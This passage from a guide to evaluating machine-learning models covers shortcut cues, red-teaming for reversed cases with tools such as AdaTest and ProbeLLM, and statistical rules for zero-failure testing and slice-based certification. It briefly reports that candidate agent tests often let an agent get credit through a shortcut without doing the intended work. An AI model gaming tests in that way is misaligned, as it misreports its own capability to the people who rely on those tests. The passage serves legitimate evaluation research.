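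Matton and colleagues trained six small models on data where the cue was strongly linked to the answer, then reversed the link in the test data. The average AUROC was 0.062, so the models ranked nearly every wrong solution above nearly every correct one. Averaging over the edits raised it to 0.725. In a second task, where the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals and the cue was gender, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.271 to 0.930.

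To check this fix, an evaluator needs new edits that the system doesn't already average over. For example, the user's opinion could appear in other words, such as "My teacher gave this full marks", or a different program could write the edits. If the evaluator reuses the original edits and the system weights them equally, the average is the same whichever version of the cue the input started with, so the system always passes, even if the model can't do maths. The fix also requires someone to name the cue in advance.

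The most informative fresh edits are those that reverse the answer, such as correcting the mistake in a wrong solution while leaving the user's opinion in place. Without the special training, averaging raised the models' AUROC on the maths task from 0.113 to only 0.609. Averaging had removed much of the user's influence, but the models were still poor at telling correct from incorrect solutions.

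## Red-teaming for reversed cases

Counterfactual edits test cues that an evaluator has already thought of. To find others, the evaluator can red-team the model by asking people or language models to look for failures. Here, red-teaming means searching for ordinary, legitimate inputs that the model should handle well but doesn't, although the term often refers to provoking a model into harmful behaviour.

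A search for reversed cases repeats five steps:

1. State the suspected shortcut, such as "a review that contains 'good' is positive".
2. Write cases in which that shortcut would give the wrong answer.
3. Run the model on them.
4. Vary each failure to see which changes make it disappear.
5. Describe in words what the failing cases share, and start again from that description.

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe a test of Microsoft's sentiment model. One tester started with "This is not good", and the model had 0 confidence that it was positive. Its confidence rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.60 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

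All four sentences are negative. The model handled "not good" perfectly, so "negated reviews" would describe the failing group too broadly. "Negative reviews in which 'I didn't think' comes before a positive word" is more accurate. The food also changes from one sentence to the next, so a careful tester would now use eggs in every sentence and change one phrase at a time.

Near misses like the pizza sentence are as useful as the failures because they show where the group ends. For each failure at the edge of a cluster, *ProbeLLM* automatically finds the most similar question that the model got right and gives both to the language model that writes the description.

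### Asking for reversals

Testers told only to find failures may find hard questions instead of reversed cases. *ProbeLLM* searches for failures of any kind, and one group it found in GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. These failures show a gap in the model's knowledge, but not that the model is following a misleading cue.

A brief for reversed cases should give testers a list of cues and a list of context markers. For reviews, the cues might include "good", "awful" and exclamation marks, and the markers might include "not", "I didn't think" and "I was expecting". Testers then write cases in which a cue suggests the wrong answer, including both negative reviews that contain "good" and positive ones that contain "awful". Each case should be easy for another person to classify. Testers should also record the right answer and the shortcut they suspect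 before they see the model's answer, because they may be tempted to adjust the answer key afterwards.

Reversing one well-chosen cue can be enough to expose a shortcut. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) put a single false article at the top of an artificial search engine's results, so that a high rank indicated the wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it had unlimited searches and access to thousands of truthful articles. People using the same search tool confirmed that the questions were still answerable.

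It also helps to give testers something to edit. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people write examples that fool a model but not another person. On its sentiment task, workers wrote more varied sentences when they edited a real review than when they started from scratch. For its hate speech task, the team hired and trained analysts. In the last three of four rounds, the analysts made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label for about half of the entries.

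The testers should include people who know the rare cases. It took a radiologist to notice that the pneumothorax detector was missing patients without chest drains. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 people, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political statements that a commercial model rated as toxic. Each person wrote some statements from their own perspective and some while role-playing the other side. Independent raters who shared the relevant perspective confirmed twice as many statements when people wrote from their own perspective as when they role-played.

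### People against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a natural language inference dataset through an early large-scale search of this kind. They paid crowd workers to fool a series of models. A worker saw a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit that label. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model chose a wrong label, at least two other people checked the example. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and began another round.

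| Round | Target model | Errors before checking | Errors after checking | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

As the models became harder to fool, the reported failures became less reliable. Checking confirmed about 62% of them in the first round and 49% in the other two. This probably happens in any such search, because as real failures become rarer, testers' mistakes make up a larger share of the reports.

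The workers were asked to find any failure, so someone had to sort the results afterwards. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all three development sets by hand by type of inference. Testers can do some of this sorting as they write each example by naming the shortcut they suspect.

### Searching with a language model

Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest, a tool that splits the work between a person and a language model. GPT-3 writes new tests that resemble earlier ones, especially those that failed or nearly failed. AdaTest runs them on the target model and shows the person the few most likely to be failures, and the person keeps the valid ones.

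In the main study, ten people with machine learning experience each did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The 24 political testers, who had no technical background, found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an improved version of the Dynabench interface. They always used the Dynabench interface first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

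Newer systems need no person during the search. *ProbeLLM* alternates between looking for new topics and making small changes to questions it has already tried. Each time it has to choose a branch of the search, it picks the one with the highest value of

*E*/*n* + β√(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of tests tried from that branch, *E* is how many of them the model failed, and *N* is the number tried from the branch above it. The first term favours branches that have already produced failures, and the second favours those that the search has barely explored. The constant β sets the balance.

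*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. When an agent fails, a language model proposes a cause and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but never saves the report it was asked for, a sibling task might require a database query whose result also has to be saved.

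Most of the 119 proposed causes that Huang and colleagues tested did not recur reliably. Of these, 48 recurred in none of the siblings, and only 20 recurred in at least two thirds of three or more siblings. Another 26 recurred less often, and 25 had too few siblings to judge. These failures were not necessarily reversals, but the result is a good reason not to skip the fourth step of the loop, because a convincing explanation of one failure is often wrong about the next case.

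Direct comparisons of people and automated testers are scarce, and the closest is from software security. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people in 20 matched pairs looked for flaws, and one member of each pair could use a language model. The assisted group found 58 flaws that the unaided group missed, while the unaided group found 16 that the assisted group missed, including ten of high severity and one critical. An agent working alone beat the average unaided person. If the same holds for reversed cases, searching with language models will find more of them, but will still miss some serious ones unless unaided people search too.

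### How many reported failures are real

Automatic checking can be much less reliable than the crowd workers were. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models against their developers' documentation. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 failures, and people confirmed 19 of them.

*ProbeLLM* did far better, perhaps because it uses only questions with definite answers, which it can look up or compute. Five annotators judged the reference answer correct for 93.6% of the questions they checked. The remaining errors could still inflate a model's failure rate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 32% of them. If 6 in every 100 reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, 6 of its 32 apparent failures, or nearly a fifth, would be errors in the reference answers.

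Tests for agents can go wrong in more ways. Huang and colleagues automatically checked that a reference solution passed each candidate test and that an agent that did nothing failed it. An AI reviewer then rejected 638 of the candidates that met both conditions. The most common fault it reported, in 565 of 1,451 attempts to build a test, was that an agent could get credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work.

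People therefore need to confirm failures before counting them, using the same rules as for edited pairs. They also need a way to set aside cases with no clear right answer. AdaTest++, the version of AdaTest in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), added a "Not sure" option for such cases.

### What a search cannot measure

A confirmed failure shows that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. BERT scored about 87% on MultiNLI but 0% on the first test set in Adversarial NLI, because Nie and colleagues had built that set entirely from examples BERT got wrong.

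The failure rate during a search is no better a measure, because it depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of *ProbeLLM*'s questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. On questions developed from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the rates were 28% and 59%. The rate also depends on what researchers count. Nie and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 9.5% for their whole dataset, while Kiela and colleagues report 33.2% for almost entirely the same data, presumably with a different denominator.

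The number of failures found in a search is a poor guide to how often a system fails. In Huang and colleagues' search, the agent built on Kimi K3 had 87 explained failures, the fifth-highest total of 22 configurations. But it had the lowest failure rate, 22.2%, when they ran 18 trials per configuration on the same set of tasks. Eighteen trials is too few for a precise ranking, but the contrast shows why they report the search and the matched trials separately.

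Finding no failures is weak evidence that a model has none. Microsoft's sentiment model made no errors on CheckList's tests of negated positive statements. Ribeiro and Lundberg's testers then searched the same topic with AdaTest and found many failures, including "I didn't think the food was that good", which the model rated as positive. AdaTest also missed failures. Its developers had used it to repair a model on six concepts until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tried another search method on the repaired model and quickly found about five more kinds of failure for each concept.

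A report that red-teaming found no problems is therefore useful evidence only if it includes a record of the search. The record should list the cues and markers that the testers tried, the number of valid cases for each, who wrote them, how long they spent, and the model's version and settings. For example, a team might report that four testers, two of them nurses, wrote 300 valid cases covering six cues, and that the model answered all of them correctly.

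### Turning a failure into a slice

Suppose testers write 80 reviews and a sentiment model gets 12 wrong, all of them negative reviews with "I didn't think" before a positive word. The 15% error rate is a poor estimate of how often the model fails, because the testers chose each sentence after seeing how the model had handled the last one. To get a better estimate, the evaluator uses the description of the failures to define a slice, collects new cases that fit it, and measures accuracy on those.

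The evaluator then searches 100,000 real reviews and finds 900 that fit the description. The model gets 50 of a random 200 wrong. Its estimated error rate on the slice is 25%, and since the slice makes up 0.9% of reviews, these errors affect about 0.2% of all reviews. (The numbers are invented, and how many cases a slice needs is a separate question.)

A slice is useful for testing only if its definition describes the input and its right answer. A slice defined as "reviews in which the model overlooks 'didn't'" would have an error rate of 100% for any model. The evaluator should choose the cases before running the model, keep all the valid ones, including those the model gets right, and leave out the failures that suggested the slice. The evaluator also needs a comparison slice of similar common cases, such as "I thought the eggs were very good". If the model is wrong on 25% of those too,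 the phrase "I didn't think" is not causing the errors.

The same approach works for images. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), a user describes a group in words, CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a huge public collection, and the user labels them. The tool is built to find failures, so anyone using it to measure a failure rate should label a random sample of the matches. If real examples are too rare to collect, the evaluator can write new ones, but the result then applies only to the written cases and does not measure how often such inputs occur.

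Developers who fix a failure on one slice of data also need to test the model on a second slice where the fix would give the wrong answer. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a sentiment model labeled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. After they retrained it on such examples, it often labeled statements about immigration as neutral, even clearly negative ones such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". Testing only on the original slice would have shown an improvement and missed the new failure.

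### Cases chosen against one model

When testers select cases because one model failed them, comparing models on those cases is biased against that model. Suppose models A and B each fail independently on 10% of a slice. On 100 cases collected from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, even though they are equally accurate on the whole slice.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 models and four datasets. They took one model at a time as the adversary, trained simple classifiers on its internal representations, and removed the test examples those classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. With the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before the filtering. The ranking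 of the models changed with the adversary. All but the weakest models fell several places when they were the adversary, and none rose. The original annotators had also disagreed disproportionately often about the labels of the remaining examples.

Their evidence on examples that people write to fool a model is thinner, but it supports the same conclusion. In the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored near chance, while RoBERTa, the target in both rounds, scored well below chance.

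None of this matters if the claim concerns a single model, because one confirmed failure refutes "the model handles negation" no matter who chose the case. To compare models, Kiela and colleagues suggest searching against several different architectures at once, keeping the tests from earlier rounds, and testing on ordinary data as well. Nie and colleagues had already targeted a group of models in their later rounds, but all of them were versions of RoBERTa, so the group lacked the necessary variety of architectures.

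Drawing fresh cases from a slice definition solves more of the problem. In the example above, A and B would both score about 90% on a random sample of the slice. The choice of slice can still be unfair to A, since testers who search only A find only A's weaknesses. An evaluator can correct for this by searching each model for weaknesses with the same effort, pooling the slice definitions, and testing every model on all of them.

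Testing a second model only on the first model's failures can also make the second look better than it is. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests against Microsoft's sentiment model, then ran them on Google's. Google's model passed all the tests about immigration, but one round of newly suggested tests found failures on the same topic, such as rating "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

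## How many test cases a capability claim needs

Suppose an evaluator collects 20 reversed cases and the model gets all of them right. A model with a 10% error rate on reversed cases would have a 12% chance of doing this, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that the error rate is below 10%. The number of cases a claim needs depends on the error rate the evaluator wants to rule out and how sure they want to be.

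### No errors in *n* cases

If the model's true error rate on a slice is *p* and the cases are independent, it answers *n* cases in a row correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough cases that

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to software that estimates shop customers' ages. For *p* = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 cases.

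| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Random inputs needed if 2% are reversed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

Ruling out an error rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence takes *n* ≈ 3/*p* cases with no errors, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Here, 95% confidence means that a model with an error rate of 5% or more would pass all 59 cases less than 5% of the time, not that a model that passes them all has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 5%.

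The last column gives averages, so about half of all random samples of 2,950 inputs would contain fewer than 59 reversed cases. An evaluator who wanted to be 95% sure of getting 59 would need about 3,600 inputs. Searching for reversed cases or writing them usually takes much less work.

This method is impractical for very rare errors. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

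The bound also applies only to the population the cases came from. If four testers wrote them, it covers the cases those testers would tend to write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Users' inputs may differ from both. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some connection between the test inputs and the real ones. The failures could all involve a kind of input that is common in use but nearly absent from the test.

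### When the model makes some errors

Good models often fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a 1% error rate is well within a 5% limit, but it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 59 cases. An evaluator who uses more cases can allow a few errors.

The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, finds the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result. If the model made *k* errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur exactly 5% of the time. The evaluator accepts the slice if that bound is no higher than the limit. For a 5% limit, the requirements are:

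| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a model with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

At 90% confidence the same limit takes 45, 77, 105 and 132 cases, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation.

The evaluator has to choose a row before running the model. Someone who starts with 59 cases, sees one error, and then adds 34 more has given the model two chances to pass, which raises the true risk of accepting a bad model above 5%.

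The margin of error that most people learn first, 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) for an accuracy of *a* on *n* cases, works badly here. It is zero for any perfect score, which would imply complete certainty however few cases were tested. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that 95% intervals computed this way contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

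Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. That is good advice for reporting a score, but the exact method's extra caution is useful for a pass mark. Under the Wilson method, a model would meet a 5% error limit after 52 cases without an error, and a model with an error rate of exactly 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time.

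### Telling reversal from guessing

A model that fails on a slice may be guessing, or it may be following a cue to the wrong answer. On a two-choice task with 30 cases, a model that guesses gets about 15 right. The probability that it gets 10 or fewer right is about 0.049, so a score that low is reasonable evidence of reversal.

Thirty cases are enough to detect a strong reversal but not a mild one. A model with a true accuracy of 20% on the slice would get 10 or fewer right 97% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 40% would do so only 29% of the time. Detecting the milder reversal four times out of five would take about 150 cases.

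The slice also needs a balance of cases where the right answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no". Otherwise, a model can score zero just by always saying "no", as two models did on X-rays showing a collapsed lung.

A model that guesses on 30 four-option questions would choose the wrong answer suggested by the cue about 7 or 8 times. The probability that it would do so 13 or more times is only 0.02. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted such answers in a test about industrial maintenance. When they inverted the sensor conditions in a question, so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose it 63% of the time.

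### Twenty slices at once

The more slices an evaluator tests, the more likely a bad model is to pass at least one by chance. Suppose the model's error rate is 5% on each of 20 slices, with 59 cases in each. It has about a 5% chance of making no errors on any given slice, but a 63% chance of making no errors on at least one. An evaluator who then reports that the model is reliable on the slices without errors will often be wrong.

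A Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% risk equally among the slices. With 20 slices, each gets 0.25%, and the condition becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.0025. For *p* = 5% this takes 117 cases per slice, or 2,340 in total. Going from 1 slice to 20 only doubles the number of cases needed per slice.

The correction isn't needed if the model must pass every slice to be accepted. A model with a bad slice is then accepted only if that slice passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other slices there are. So 59 cases per slice are enough.

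Requiring zero errors can reject good models. A model with a 0.5% error rate on every slice would get through 20 slices of 59 cases each without an error only about 0.3% of the time. Evaluators with many slices should therefore nearly always allow some errors and collect more cases.

The same correction applies to a test for reversal. With 20 slices, a score of 10 out of 30 on one of them is no longer surprising if the model is guessing, so the evaluator should look for 6 or fewer correct answers.

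### Near-copies of one template

These calculations all assume that the cases are independent. Suppose an evaluator fills each of six sentence templates with ten different names, making 60 cases. If changing the name never changes whether the model is right, the test contains only six independent cases. Six correct answers rule out only error rates above 39%, while 60 independent correct answers would rule out rates above 5%.

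Most sets of near-copies are less extreme. The usual correction divides the number of cases by the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Kaur gives an example with 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. This is a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a model that describes the clustering directly (a beta-binomial) over putting the reduced number into the exact formula.

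De Silva and colleagues generated 6,690 questions from 118 rules written by engineers, and estimated that they carried only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For an accuracy near 74%, that widens the 95% margin of error from about 1 percentage point to nearly 8. The benchmark therefore can't rank the top three models, which scored within one point of each other.

Running the model repeatedly on the same case also adds limited information. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), 256 attempts per problem were worth only about two independent observations for estimating a benchmark's average score. Repeats show how consistent the model is on a problem, but testing new problems is a better use of the budget.

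Repeats can also make a published result hard to interpret. Kaur describes a model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would see a harmful response.

The simplest solution is to write one case per template. If near-copies are useful for other reasons, the evaluator can count each set of them as one case, which the model fails if it gets any member wrong. A counterfactual pair also counts as one case.

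### Why a held-out slice wears out

If developers retrain a model on the 3 cases it got wrong out of 59, a perfect score on the same 59 may mean only that it has memorised those 3. Keeping the test cases secret prevents this, but the developers still see the score after each attempt and will keep the changes that raised it, including changes that helped only on those cases. Secrecy is still worthwhile, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that keeps models from being exposed to the test data in advance. The programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

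Testing each retrained version on fresh cases prevents adaptation to the test set, but a version can still pass by luck. If a team submits ten versions that each have a 5% error rate, and the evaluator tests each on 59 new cases, there is a 39% chance that at least one makes no errors. The evaluator can limit this risk by halving the allowed chance of a lucky pass with each attempt, from 2.5% for the first to 1.25% for the second, and so on. The total risk then stays below 5% however many attempts there are. To support a claim that the error rate is below 5%, with no errors allowed, the first three attempts need 72, 86 and 99 cases. Each retry therefore needs only 13 or 14 more cases than the one before, but the evaluator has to collect a whole new set each time.

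### A sample decision rule

An evaluator could combine these ideas into a rule for the harmful-request detector. Crossing each of five cues with the right answer gives 20 slices. The evaluator writes down the following rule before testing:

1. **Slices.** Each slice has 234 cases. The detector passes if it makes at most 5 errors on every slice, which rules out an error rate above 5%.
2. **Pairs.** The test includes 150 counterfactual pairs in which the edit reverses the right answer. The detector passes if it gets at most 7 pairs wrong, which rules out a pair consistency below 90%.
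3. **Retraining.** After any change to the detector, the evaluator collects new cases and new pairs. The second attempt allows 4 errors per slice and 6 failed pairs, and the third allows 3 and 5.
4. **Certificate.** If the detector passes everything, the evaluator issues a certificate that names the cues tested and the known cues not tested.

A detector that was unacceptable on at least one slice would have at most a 2.2% chance of passing on the first attempt and about a 3.3% chance over all three attempts. If no case belonged to more than one slice, a detector with a 0.5% error rate on every slice would pass all 20 slices on the first attempt about 97% of the time. With a 1% error rate, it would do so about 53% of the time.

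That last figure also shows why the test labels need to be accurate. If 1% of them are wrong, even a perfect detector has only about an even chance of passing.

The 20 slices would need 4,680 cases if each case counted only once. But every request has a value for each of the five cues, so it can count towards one slice in each grid. A balanced set of 936 requests would fill all 20 slices. The guarantee against accepting a bad detector still holds, because it depends only on the chance that the bad slice passes.

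The evaluator also has to fix the detector's threshold before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues instead set it afterwards, so that their age estimator catches every under-age customer, and then report how many adults it would wrongly stop. In one simulation with 600 under-age cases, it stopped 29% of adults. This shows the trade-off between catching every under-age customer and wrongly stopping adults, but they acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the system look more reliable than it is.

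Publishing the limits in advance, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends for regulators, prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the result. For the detector, the certificate might read:

> On its first attempt, version 4 of the detector, with a threshold of 0.6, had an error rate below 5% on each of 20 slices and pair consistency above 90%. The tests covered five cues: alarming words, hostile tone, chemistry, length, and mentions of money. They did not cover the language of the request, images, or conversations of several turns. Four people wrote the cases, one per template.

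A capability claim should also give the exact number of errors and cases for each slice. This is not yet common practice. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers for a rate of harmful responses.

### Floors and weighted averages

The sample rule sets a floor for each slice. An alternative is to combine the slices into one number. If slice *i* makes up a share *f* of real inputs, has an error rate *e*, and each error there does harm *h*, the expected harm per input is

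Σ *f*_*i* × *h*_*i* × *e*_*i*.

When *h* is equal for all slices, this is the ordinary frequency-weighted error rate. It is the right measure if all errors do the same harm and someone knows how often each kind of input occurs. Neither condition usually holds for reversed cases. In the worked example, the frequency-weighted average ranked the shortcut model first, but if an error on a reversed case does just 7% more harm than an error on a common one, the model that learned the concept has the lower expected harm.

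Weighting by harm is better in principle, but the weights are hard to justify. Two reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred on how many blocked programming questions are as bad as one missed fraud, and so choose different models. In an average, a large improvement on easy inputs can also offset a complete failure on a small group, which the people in that group have little reason to accept.

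A floor can also block a useful system because of a slice that almost no user will ever encounter, and a developer who lists fewer cues faces fewer floors. The lowest score is also noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 95% on all 20 slices and each slice has 59 cases, its lowest observed score will typically be about 90%. Differences between models' lowest raw scores will therefore be partly due to chance.

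A sensible compromise is to use floors to decide which models are acceptable and a harm-weighted average to choose among them. The floors can also depend on harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a proposal for software that reads financial documents, has the process owner set a separate maximum error rate for each kind of critical error. For the detector, a 10% limit might be enough for false alarms about programming, while missed requests for help with poisoning might need a 1% limit. Testing those limits with no errors allowed takes 29 and 299 cases, respectively.

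The strength of evidence needed can also depend on the harm a wrong decision would cause. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 test cases without a failure. This is about three times the 299 in the table above, because even the safe model would sometimes fail, which makes a run without failures weaker evidence that the model is safe.

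### What official texts require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies".

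Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum score or number of test cases and does not mention subgroups, so a provider could apparently declare a single average accuracy under this article. High-risk systems must also comply with other articles of the Act. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

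The US Food and Drug Administration goes into much more detail for medical devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), warns that acceptable results in some subgroups can mask worse results in others, and that models can learn features that are "spurious to the identification or treatment of the disease". It recommends a plan for analysing subgroups by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. A chest drain could be one of these other factors, but the manufacturer would have to identify it.

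Under the draft, if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study needs enough patients in that subgroup to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, "subgroup performance does not need to be statistically powered for each subgroup", though the study should include reasonable numbers. A device could therefore meet this recommendation with a subgroup sample too small to rule out a serious failure.

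Several other recommendations match the rules above. Manufacturers should justify the sample size and choose their method for handling multiple comparisons in advance, keep the test data hidden from developers, account for repeated measurements of the same patient, and avoid adjusting the model based on the test results. The FDA typically uses two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% risk on each side. By that standard, ruling out a 5% error rate takes 72 clean cases instead of the 59 needed with a one-sided 95% bound.

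None of this is binding, and the document is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. In a statistical report the following month, NIST asked evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader testing framework meant to be adaptable to many kinds of AI system. An international network of government evaluators has published a best-practice document on automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), but it excludes the interpretation of results.
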